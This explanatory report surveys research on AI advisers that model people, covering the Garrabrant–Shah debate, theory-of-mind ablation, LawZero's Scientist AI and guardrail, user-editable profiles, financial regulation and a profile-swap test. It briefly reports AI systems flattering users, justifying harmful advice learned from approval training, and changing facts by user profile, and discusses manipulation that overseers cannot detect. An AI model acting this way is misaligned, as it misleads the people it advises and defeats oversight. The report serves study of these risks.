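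Even if an AI doesn't model people, the engineers may still approve its bad designs. If they reject a bad design, adjust the AI and try again, they may eventually produce a version whose bad designs they fail to catch. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection effect to be weaker than the pressure from a human model, because it acts only when the engineers run a check, while an AI with a human model can optimise for approval every time it works on a design.

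They also worry about programming errors. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. A system that predicts people's reactions needs only a small change to start exploiting them, whereas a fault in a system that has data only on tunnels and timetables is more likely to produce a bad timetable. The worst case is a system that has learned what people value but pursues the opposite because of a misplaced minus sign.

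Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid. If a system has no model of people, somebody has to turn "design a good transport system" into an exact specification, and such specifications usually leave out things people care about. The task also contains information about people. For example, the best distance between stations depends on how far passengers will walk, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it. For some tasks, modelling people may be the best way to perform well. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their arguments are decisive, but they want more research on systems without human models because nearly all practical work on AI safety relied on such models when they wrote.

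### Can overseers tell help from manipulation?

Garrabrant, who worked at the institute that Karnofsky had criticised in 2012, discussed the proposal in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant had a clearer idea of why modelling people is "close" to manipulating them. He thought the main problem was that overseers could not tell the two apart, even if they could inspect the system's internal workings.

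A helpful adviser and a manipulative one could both predict that a patient expects a long scar, and that telling her about the small cuts will make her more willing to have surgery. They would differ only in how they used the prediction. Garrabrant thought that after 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but saw no hope of telling whether it was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all human modelling would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

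Shah replied that human modelling is a matter of degree and depends mainly on the task. A physics system needs little knowledge of people, while a marketing system needs a lot. Shah accepted during the discussion that some kinds of oversight add to this knowledge, because a system learns more about how people think if they judge its reasoning as well as its results. Shah's rough guess was that this would increase a physics system's knowledge of people tenfold, but a marketing system's by only 1%.

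Shah thought human oversight was worth that drawback, because a system that had to discover how to reason on its own might do so in ways nobody understood. And if the system had goals and became far more capable than people, it could quickly learn about them when that became useful.

Garrabrant and Shah both thought that a plan based only on systems without human models would probably fail. Garrabrant was pessimistic about the alternatives, so he still wanted researchers to explore it, while Shah was much more hopeful about human oversight. Later evidence gives some support to Garrabrant's worry. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, and it justified its harmful advice as good for the user. However, overseers can test whether a system gives worse advice to people who are easier to mislead.

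By Shah's standard, estimating a patient's risk of complications requires little knowledge of how people think, but advising her also involves explaining that risk, which requires more.

### Removing theory of mind from a language model

Language models learn from human writing, so they learn about people whether or not their designers want them to. Researchers have looked for the parts of a model responsible for theory of mind, and it might be possible to remove those parts.

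The experiment in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) did not clearly separate theory of mind from models' other abilities. Researchers masked about one in 100,000 of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Scores on theory-of-mind tests fell sharply, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. Masking random parameters had no such effect. But most of the models also did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and one model, Jamba-1.5-Mini, got better at theory of mind. The masking seems to work by disrupting one method of encoding the positions of words, so it may have damaged the models' ability to follow a story rather than their understanding of minds.

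Sahin and colleagues found a reason to doubt that a clean removal is possible. The components they identified help a model handle Sally's outdated belief about her marble, but they serve a similar function when a photograph is out of date or when a program copies a list and then changes the original. The researchers extracted the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories and added it to the same components while the model read stories about beliefs. Adding this signal changed the model's answers slightly more than adding the signal from the belief stories did. The experiment did not test removal, but disabling these components would probably also make the model worse at reading code and keeping track of objects.

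Theory of mind also seems to overlap with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond their literal words. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 language models on both. Models that did better on one usually did better on the other (a correlation of 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic ability better than general language scores did. When the researchers switched off the units most responsive to mental states, models also got worse at keeping track of objects.

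A model that lost these abilities would be a poor adviser even if it gave everyone the same report. For example, if a traveller asked whether it could tell her the time of the next train, it might answer only "yes".

Training a chatbot not to say that it is conscious or has feelings, as companies do, has a different effect. According to *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), models' tendency to make such claims can be separated from their theory of mind. A chatbot that denies having feelings may therefore be just as good at working out what its user feels.

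Never training an AI on human writing may keep it from modelling people more reliably. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a computer-generated world instead. But such an AI would also lack the medical knowledge that people have written down.

### The Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, takes the second approach. Its proposed Scientist AI would learn as much as possible about the world, including people, but its training would give it no reason to influence them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with current assistants, which become sycophantic because companies train them to please their users. In mid-2026 the Scientist AI was still a design with a mathematical argument for its safety, and LawZero was building and testing its parts.

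The first step is to separate facts from records of what people said. LawZero would treat only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. If a forum user wrote in 2009 that an operation leaves a long scar, the training data would record that the user wrote this, which is true even if the claim is false. The system then has to estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why the user made it.

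This should make the system harder to mislead by repetition. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model might start to repeat the claims, but the Scientist AI should mainly learn about the people who make them. It would therefore need a good understanding of people from the start, because it has to consider what somebody believed and wanted to explain why they wrote something false.

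The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might give a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Its training aims at the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data D:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P(y\mid x,D)$$

The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions. Its analysis is impersonal in the sense that anyone who submits the same question with the same context gets the same probability, though a patient can include her age and the blood thinner she takes in that context.

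A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Suppose the question is whether a patient will be able to play the violin six weeks after surgery, and the Explainer proposes "the surgeon will use small cuts". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 95%, and puts her chance of playing at 90% with small cuts and 40% without them, the answer is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 88%. The system can show the patient the statement along with the figure. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral, because the Predictor checks what it proposes.

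### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The design deals with influence through consequence-invariant training, in which the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Its designers can score it on how well it predicts which patients in existing records chose surgery, but they must not reward it when patients choose surgery after reading its answers or when patients like the answers. They must not even choose between two versions of the Predictor by checking which made fewer errors after release.

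*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a formal definition. Let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)\quad\text{for every such }\sigma$$

For example, if surgery and tablets were equally likely and otherwise interchangeable in the model, swapping their labels must not change any score. A bonus for each patient who chose surgery would break this rule. But the protection covers only futures that can be swapped in this way, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify from a system's behaviour that it follows the rule.

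In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that training must exclude the expected effects of a system's answers as well as the observed ones. A system trained to reduce its future errors could do so by giving biased answers that led engineers to provide it with more computing power.

The design removes the Predictor's incentive to influence people, but the rule doesn't stop it from learning how its answers affect them. It can answer questions about those effects like any others.

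### Predictions that come true because somebody reads them

Some forecasts change what they predict. Suppose a patient asks how likely she is to finish a course of tablets. If she reads a figure above 50%, she will be encouraged and have a 90% chance of finishing. If she reads a lower figure, she will have a 20% chance. A forecast of 90% would then be correct, and so would a forecast of 20%. Both meet the condition

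$$q=Q\bigl(y\mid x,\ \text{do}(\text{announce } q)\bigr)$$

where "do" means that the Predictor works out what would happen if the system announced the figure q.

If designers rewarded a system for how accurate its forecast was after release, it would learn to tell the patient 90%, which would help her, because a patient with a 90% chance of finishing is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. But if the two possible chances were 80% and 10%, the same reward would favour telling her 10%, which would discourage her.

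*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests making predictions as if the AI did not exist or had no effect on the world. This removes the AI's incentive to influence outcomes through its predictions, but the resulting forecast describes a patient who never reads it. If she has a 60% chance of recovery without a forecast, and reading that figure raises her chance to 90%, the forecast is wrong once she reads it.

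In the 2026 version, the Predictor works out what would follow from each possible announcement. A separate program, the scaffold, then chooses among the figures that would come true if announced, following written rules that people can inspect. For instance, it could choose the figure with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it could instead ignore consequences and choose the figure that implies least about the future. They say that answering such "what if" questions accurately is still an open problem.

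The scaffold will influence this patient whichever of the two figures it gives her. But people can inspect the rule and object to it, which they couldn't do if the preference were hidden inside the Predictor.

Earlier designs for question-answering AIs, known as oracles, were often meant to contain a superintelligent system that might already have goals. LawZero hopes to train a system that never develops goals.

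### The guardrail has to predict the reader

The scaffold also decides whether to release an answer at all. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, which estimates how much more likely a harmful event H becomes if the system releases the figure q than if it withholds it:

$$\Delta=\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid c,\text{release } q)-\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold})$$

Here c is the context, and logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold set by the designers, the user sees only "noprediction".

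In an example from LawZero, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and the system would presumably withhold the figure.

To make this estimate, the guardrail has to predict what the reader will do with the answer. In Yudkowsky's example, a true but hopeless prognosis leads a patient to end their life. A guardrail that checked only whether the prognosis was true would release it. To prevent the harm, it must also predict how the patient will react.

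With a user model, the guardrail could better judge whether to release information. The same prognosis might be dangerous for one patient, useful to another who wants to put her affairs in order, and essential for her surgeon. The formula can account for these differences because the context can include earlier questions. Without such information, the guardrail has only the question to judge from, and would release the prognosis to all three or withhold it from all three.

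If the guardrail does use a user model, the report is no longer fully impersonal, because who is asking affects whether the system shows the probability, though not the probability itself. Withholding can also give the answer away, since a patient who knows that the system holds back only bad news will infer from "no prediction" that the news is bad.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that when an AI is released for public use, users should not be able to ask it about the behaviour of agents. They give the example of asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Taken literally, the restriction would also stop a patient from asking whether she is likely to keep taking her tablets.

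A company with full access could ask such questions freely. Suppose a private clinic wants to sell more operations. It uses a program to generate a hundred messages and query the Predictor for how likely a particular patient is to book surgery after reading each one. The first message scores 40%, the second 47% and the seventy-third 61%, the highest, so the clinic sends her the seventy-third. Each score was the Predictor's undistorted estimate, with no preference for surgery built in. The clinic had that preference, and it used the Predictor's theory of mind to find the message most likely to persuade her.

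The guardrail would stop such manipulation only if its designers had counted it as a harm. Bengio was asked after the talk who decides what is right and wrong, and he answered that people should set the limits, preferably through democratic choice.

### What the safety result assumes

*Safety from Honesty* includes a theorem about the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much additional harm even with the guardrail in place:

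$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

When all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within any group. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

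The theorem follows easily from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Nobody can calculate either directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. Researchers could disprove the first claim by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it.

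*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates the argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had a 1% chance of occurring and they were independent, the chance of all of them would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors about people are unlikely to be independent. A guardrail that wrongly predicts that reassurance is good for lonely people could make the same mistake in every conversation. If there is a 1% chance that it makes this mistaken prediction, the chance that all 10,000 errors occur could be close to 1%.

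Such a mistake would also fall outside the guarantee if it came from a lack of data. The guarantee covers only harm from hidden goals in the Predictor, not honest errors, deliberate misuse, attacks through cleverly written questions, or larger systems that use the Predictor to act. It also assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if the Predictor were perfectly honest, and that nobody has chosen the training data to produce harmful answers.

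For a patient choosing between surgery and tablets, the exclusion of honest errors matters most. A single wrong or misunderstood figure could lead her to the worse treatment, even without a hidden goal or a long series of coordinated errors.

### Who makes a probability usable?

The Predictor could supply the chances of recovery and harm in the surgery table, and a simple program could work out how bad the harm would have to be for medication to be the better choice. The patient would supply her own values, so nobody would have to model her. The Scientist AI fits this kind of case best, provided that designers have tested the table and enough patients read it correctly.

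This approach works less well when the patient has a false belief that the figures don't correct. The Explainer looks for statements that help to predict the answer, not for facts that the reader lacks. If the size of the cuts doesn't affect the chance of recovery, the explanation may leave it out, and a patient who wrongly expects a long scar may still refuse surgery. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would let people question each part of an explanation in as much depth as they like, but this patient has no reason to ask about a scar they already expect.

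An adviser that never lies can still leave out the fact that would change a patient's mind, so the system's honesty doesn't solve this problem either. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, such a system would not lie when it states something with confidence, although it might not reveal everything it knows. That may be enough for a guardrail, since people can refuse any action that the system doesn't confidently rate as safe.

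A doctor could make up for this by asking the patient what she expects from the operation. A clinic with too few doctors might instead have a language model discuss the Predictor's figures with patients. The theory of mind would then be in the language model, along with any habits it had picked up from training on users' approval.

The Predictor could check each of the language model's statements and block the false ones, but this would not catch a conversation that gave many more true points for surgery than for tablets. A fixed rule could require an equal number of points for each, but the language model could still put the strongest points on one side. To detect that, the guardrail would have to estimate whether this patient would choose differently if she knew everything relevant, which would require knowing what she believes and values.

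## Ways to tailor advice under the person's control

Good advice may require knowing what a patient believes and values, but an adviser doesn't have to infer this without her knowledge. The patient can supply the information herself, correct a system's guesses, or keep the information in an assistant that works for her rather than the clinic.

| Design | What the system knows about her | Where the knowledge comes from |
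|---|---|---|
| Values exercise | How much she minds each outcome | Her answers |
| Separate analyst and explainer | Her situation (analyst), and also her beliefs and reading level (explainer) | Her records, her answers and the explainer's guesses |
| Editable profile | Whatever the system has inferred or saved | The system's guesses and her corrections |
| Personal AI | Possibly a great deal, which the outside adviser never sees | Her files and past conversations |

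### Sorting a table by stated values

In a values exercise, which patient decision aids often include, a person says how much she wants or minds each outcome. A program then uses her answers to sort a table whose contents are the same for everyone. The program needs no theory of mind, because it only does arithmetic with her answers.

The answers may be shaky, though. In the surgery example, the program needs L, which is how bad the serious harm would be compared with how good recovery would be. Few people could state such a number, so the program might ask for the largest risk of harm, p, that she would accept in exchange for a certain recovery. Then

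$$L=\frac{1}{p}$$

If she answers 25%, L is 4 and medication comes out slightly ahead. If she answers 30%, L is 3.3 and surgery comes out slightly ahead. She may not know which figure is her real limit, so the program should tell her that the recommendation changes at about 27% and that her answer is close to that.

Whoever writes the questions can also bias the result. Suppose L is 4, the weeks off work would lower the value of surgery to her by 0.03 on the same scale, and taking daily tablets would lower the value of medication by 0.05. Surgery is then worth 0.61 (0.80 − 0.16 − 0.03) and medication 0.60 (0.65 − 0.05). If the exercise leaves out the question about tablets, medication rises to 0.65 and scores higher than surgery. A clinic could do this without printing anything false. But every patient gets the same questions, so a doctor can spot the omission before anyone uses the exercise.

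False beliefs do less damage if the questions are about outcomes instead of treatments. A patient who wrongly expects surgery to leave a long scar might say that she would hate one. Her answer doesn't count against surgery, because the table records that it needs only small cuts. If the question is which treatments to rule out, she will rule out surgery, and the program will hide the row that shows the cuts are small. Strict limits can also hide a treatment she might accept. If she asks for no more than two weeks off work and surgery needs three, a filter removes it, although she might have accepted the third week to stop taking tablets. Moving surgery down the list would be safer than removing it.

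### Separating the analyst from the explainer

A language model can reword a report to suit a particular reader, which a values exercise can't do, but it may change the substance along with the wording. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked a chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they changed its internal representation of the user to someone of low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights.

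One remedy is to split the work. An analyst, which could be a program or a person, works out the options and makes a recommendation from the facts of the case. An explainer, usually a language model, rewords the result for the reader but has no authority to change it. A checking program then compares the two versions. If F is the set of facts in the analysis, K the key facts that every reader must receive, and E the facts in the reworded version, the check is

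$$K\subseteq E\subseteq F,\qquad \text{recommendation}(E)=\text{recommendation}(F)$$

The explainer may not drop a key fact, add a fact of its own or change the recommendation. This rule would catch the false statement about flights. It also means that, for a patient who expects a long scar, the explainer can mention the small cuts only if the analyst included them. The analyst therefore has to produce more facts than any one reader needs.

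This check, like the Predictor's check on a language model, would miss a one-sided selection of true points. The designers could prevent that by also fixing which points the explainer includes, but the explainer could still change how much emphasis each point gets.

In the stock-ranking trial, Rahman and colleagues had the AI argue for the same ranking, with the same evidence in the same order, whether or not it used facts about a participant's life. Many more people changed their rankings when it used those facts. A check that covered only facts about the companies would have passed both versions. A stricter check could treat "you value security, so this company suits you" as an added claim and block it, but then the explainer couldn't relate the analysis to the reader's life at all.

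Advice can also influence people who doubt it. In the same trial, people whose first rankings were further from the AI's changed them more towards the AI's, even though they judged its advice less correct. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were more susceptible. Rahman and colleagues recommend that systems show users the AI's goals and the personal information it uses, and let them control the personalisation.

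### Profiles that users can see and edit

Chen and colleagues built an early version of such a control, called TalkTuner. It shows a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, with a confidence score for each, and lets the user change the estimates.

The chatbot, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, doesn't store these guesses as a list. To find them, the researchers had language models play users with known traits, which produced thousands of artificial conversations. They then trained a probe for each trait, a simple formula that reads the trait from the numbers inside the model:

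$$P(\text{trait})=\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$$

Here x is a list of 5,120 internal numbers, θ is the probe's learned weights, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The probes were right at least 94% of the time on artificial conversations left out of their training.

To change a guess, the system uses a second set of probes and pushes x in the direction v that goes with the desired trait:

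$$x\;\rightarrow\;x+Nv$$

where N sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried this with 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the model towards opposite values of a trait and had GPT-4 judge which answer fitted which value. It matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait. The internal picture therefore affects the advice.

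Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Even a wrong guess could help explain the advice. When one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman.

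Editing the profile showed users differences that a single answer could not. A participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after lowering the socioeconomic setting. Three participants found that they got more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. Five people found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, but participants overall strongly wanted to be able to see and change the profile. Most participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently.

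An adviser could not learn from TalkTuner's four traits that a patient expects a long scar. Later products can store more specific information as text, such as the "financial memories" that people can save in ChatGPT's finance feature. An entry such as "needs this money next year" is easier to check than a percentage for social class, and more useful to a financial adviser.

However, editing a text profile doesn't necessarily change what the model infers. If a patient deletes her age from a saved profile and then mentions her pension, a language model can still guess her age. TalkTuner avoids this problem by changing the model's internal activations, but only for traits that have a probe.

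A patient is also unlikely to change an entry that reads "expects surgery to leave a long scar", because it describes her belief accurately, even if the belief is wrong. To help her, the system has to show the fact beside the belief. And she can't tell from a visible profile how the system uses it. Even a correct entry can make a chatbot more inclined to agree with her, as the studies of memory and sycophancy found.

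### A personal AI that reads the adviser's report

The patient could instead keep her profile from the adviser. The clinic would send everyone the same report, and an assistant on her own phone would use her history and habits to explain it to her. The clinic would then need no user model, and the explanation would come from an assistant with no treatments to sell.

An outside adviser may respond to the assistant, though. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what a client's personal AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the client will consult it. Suppose the adviser wants a client with no view of her own to put 50% of her savings into shares, and her AI will recommend 30%. She follows the adviser's recommendation unless she also consults her AI, in which case she averages the two.

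| Chance that she consults her AI | Adviser recommends | Her choice without the AI | Her choice with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | Does not arise |
| 50% | 54% | 54% | 42% |
| 100% | 70% | Does not arise | 50% |

In general, the adviser's best recommendation to a client with no view of her own is

$$S=r+\frac{pt}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p}\,(r-s)$$

where r is the adviser's target, s is the AI's recommendation, p is the chance that she consults it, and t is the weight she gives the AI relative to the adviser. Here t is 1.

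If the adviser is right that 50% is best for her, exaggeration helps her when she always consults a mistaken AI. But the adviser could also be aiming for 50% because it earns the most commission. If 30% is best for her and the adviser knows that she always asks her AI, the adviser recommends 70% and she still ends up at 50%, so the predictable second opinion doesn't protect her.

This result depends on her taking the adviser's figure at face value. An assistant that read the report and pointed out that the evidence in it didn't support 70% would be harder to offset than one that only gave its own number. Liu and Sinchaisri model a second recommendation but don't consider an assistant that examines the first.

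They also ran an experiment in which 69 people on a university course forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. When participants saw advice labelled as coming from a city's AI and a personal AI, they based their final forecasts on their own first forecast with a weight of 0.35, the city's AI with 0.37 and the personal AI with 0.28. The researchers had set all the recommendations in advance, so the weights measure how people use such advice but not how good a real assistant would be.

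In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants got it in none of these ten rounds, and only three got it in all of them. A clinic that relies on patients' own assistants to correct misunderstandings would probably fail many patients, because some won't ask and others will give up.

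The assistant also brings back the risks of a user model. It may know more about the patient than any clinic could, and its maker may train it on her approval. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people who believe that their AI knows relevant private facts about them give its advice more weight, whether or not it uses those facts well.

### How the law grades personal advice

Financial regulators have long had to decide when advice is personal enough for stricter rules to apply. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires many investment advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe, who had a criminal record and was no longer registered, from publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act's exclusion for genuine publications covered the newsletters, and that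 Congress had mainly been concerned with personalised advice. Lowe could keep publishing as long as communication with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal".

The ruling fits the idea that an adviser who knows a client has a special opportunity to abuse her trust. It doesn't imply that impersonal advice is harmless, since a fixed message also changed people's opinions in the political experiments. Chatbots are hard to classify as personal or impersonal. Millions of people can use the same chatbot, just as they can read the same newsletter, but each gets an answer that depends on what they type.

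Britain has added an intermediate category called "targeted support". *PS25/22* (2025), a policy statement from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, sets out the rules. Firms may suggest a course of action to groups of consumers with common characteristics, without the full assessment that individual advice requires. The FCA made the rules final on 26 February 2026, and they took effect on 6 April.

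Targeted support applies a population model to a narrow group, plus enough facts about a customer to place her in it. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that a firm offering this support must judge whether a suggestion suits the group, not the individual, and must tell customers about the limits of the service and the characteristics of their group. Thirteen firms had applied for permission by July (Professional Adviser, *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation*, 2026). In October the savings app Plum obtained permission and planned to be among the first to deliver the service through AI (Professional Adviser, *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market*, 2026). A chatbot that delivers such suggestions could learn much more about a customer than which group she belongs to, and checking that a suggestion suits the group would not show how the chatbot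 used that extra information.

On 2 December 2026 the FCA finalised rules that will add a further grade by making it easier to give individual advice about a single decision. They take effect on 2 June 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*).

Before targeted support launched, FCA researchers tested how people would understand it. Almond, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Reading between the lines*, showed 8,947 people either general guidance about investing or a suggestion, aimed at people in similar circumstances, to invest spare cash. More people found the suggestion easy to understand (82%, against 75% for guidance), but more also found it invasive (39% against 32%) and thought it was meant as personalised financial advice (51% against 40%). People may therefore trust a suggestion for a group as if somebody had examined their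 own case.

Telling people which facts the suggestion relied on, including their savings, debts and tolerance for risk, helped a little. They correctly answered an average of 2.11 of three questions about key information, compared with 1.93 without the list. Their overall understanding did not detectably change.

The share of people who chose to invest or look at other options did not differ detectably between the suggestion and the guidance. TISA's *Designing Targeted Support for Attitudes to Investing* (2026), a study partly funded by members of a British financial trade body, found larger effects. In it, 4,719 adults divided an imaginary £10,000 between cash and several funds. When the recommendation used only their age and income, 53% put the largest share of the money into the recommended fund. When it also used one attitude they had stated, 63% to 66% did.

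TISA's study measured what a stated attitude adds to a recommendation, while the FCA's compared a suggestion with guidance and was designed mainly to measure understanding. Neither study involved real money or measured whether people chose well.

TISA's results also show a danger in adapting advice to whatever people say about themselves. Tolerance for risk is a value, but an expectation about share returns is a belief and may be false. People who preferred to keep their money in Britain invested an average of £7,450 when offered a British fund, compared with £5,050 among similar people who got no recommendation. The study presents this as a first step towards more diversified investing. But if the preference comes from a mistaken idea about foreign shares, the recommendation gets people to invest more without correcting that idea.

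Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans apply regardless of how personal the advice is.

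The ban is narrower than this report's definition of manipulation. For example, it wouldn't apply to an adviser that speaks firmly because a patient yields to firm voices, unless this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would also need evidence of what the system does differently for people who are easier to sway.

### The profile-swap test

A developer can gather some of that evidence by giving an adviser the same cases with profiles that differ only in one trait that doesn't affect which option is best. For example, the patient might usually go along with firm advice in one profile and like to argue in the other. This affects how easily an adviser could persuade her, but not whether surgery suits her.

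Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the developer also has to measure how often the recommendation changes by chance. Suppose there are 200 cases. The developer runs each case twice with profile A and once with profile B, then compares the first run with each of the others. The recommendation changes in 12 cases when the profile changes, and in 4 when it stays the same. The excess is

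$$\frac{12}{200}-\frac{4}{200}=6\%-2\%=4\text{ percentage points}$$

So the trait appears to change the recommendation in about one case in 25, but this could be luck. If the trait has no effect, a case that changes in only one of the two comparisons is equally likely to change in either one. If none of the 4 cases is among the 12, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. If all 4 are among the 12, the other 8 changed only when the profile did, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The developer should therefore record which cases changed as well as how many, and run more cases if the result is unclear.

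The direction of the changes also matters. The developer would have more reason to worry if the patient who goes along with firm advice got the more profitable treatment in 11 of the 12 cases than if the changes were evenly split. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, the second run with profile A will match the first, so the developer should reword profile A without changing its meaning to see how often wording alone changes the recommendation.

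The test doesn't detect an adviser that recommends the wrong treatment to everybody, or one that responds to a trait it picks up from conversation rather than the profile. It also depends on a judgement about which traits are irrelevant. A traveller's income doesn't affect whether direct flights exist, but it may be a good reason to recommend a cheaper flight.

The test also misses persuasion that does not change the recommendation. The AI in the stock trial would have shown no excess, because its ranking never depended on the participant. To detect such persuasion, the developer would have to randomly assign real people to see one of the two versions of the advice and compare their choices.
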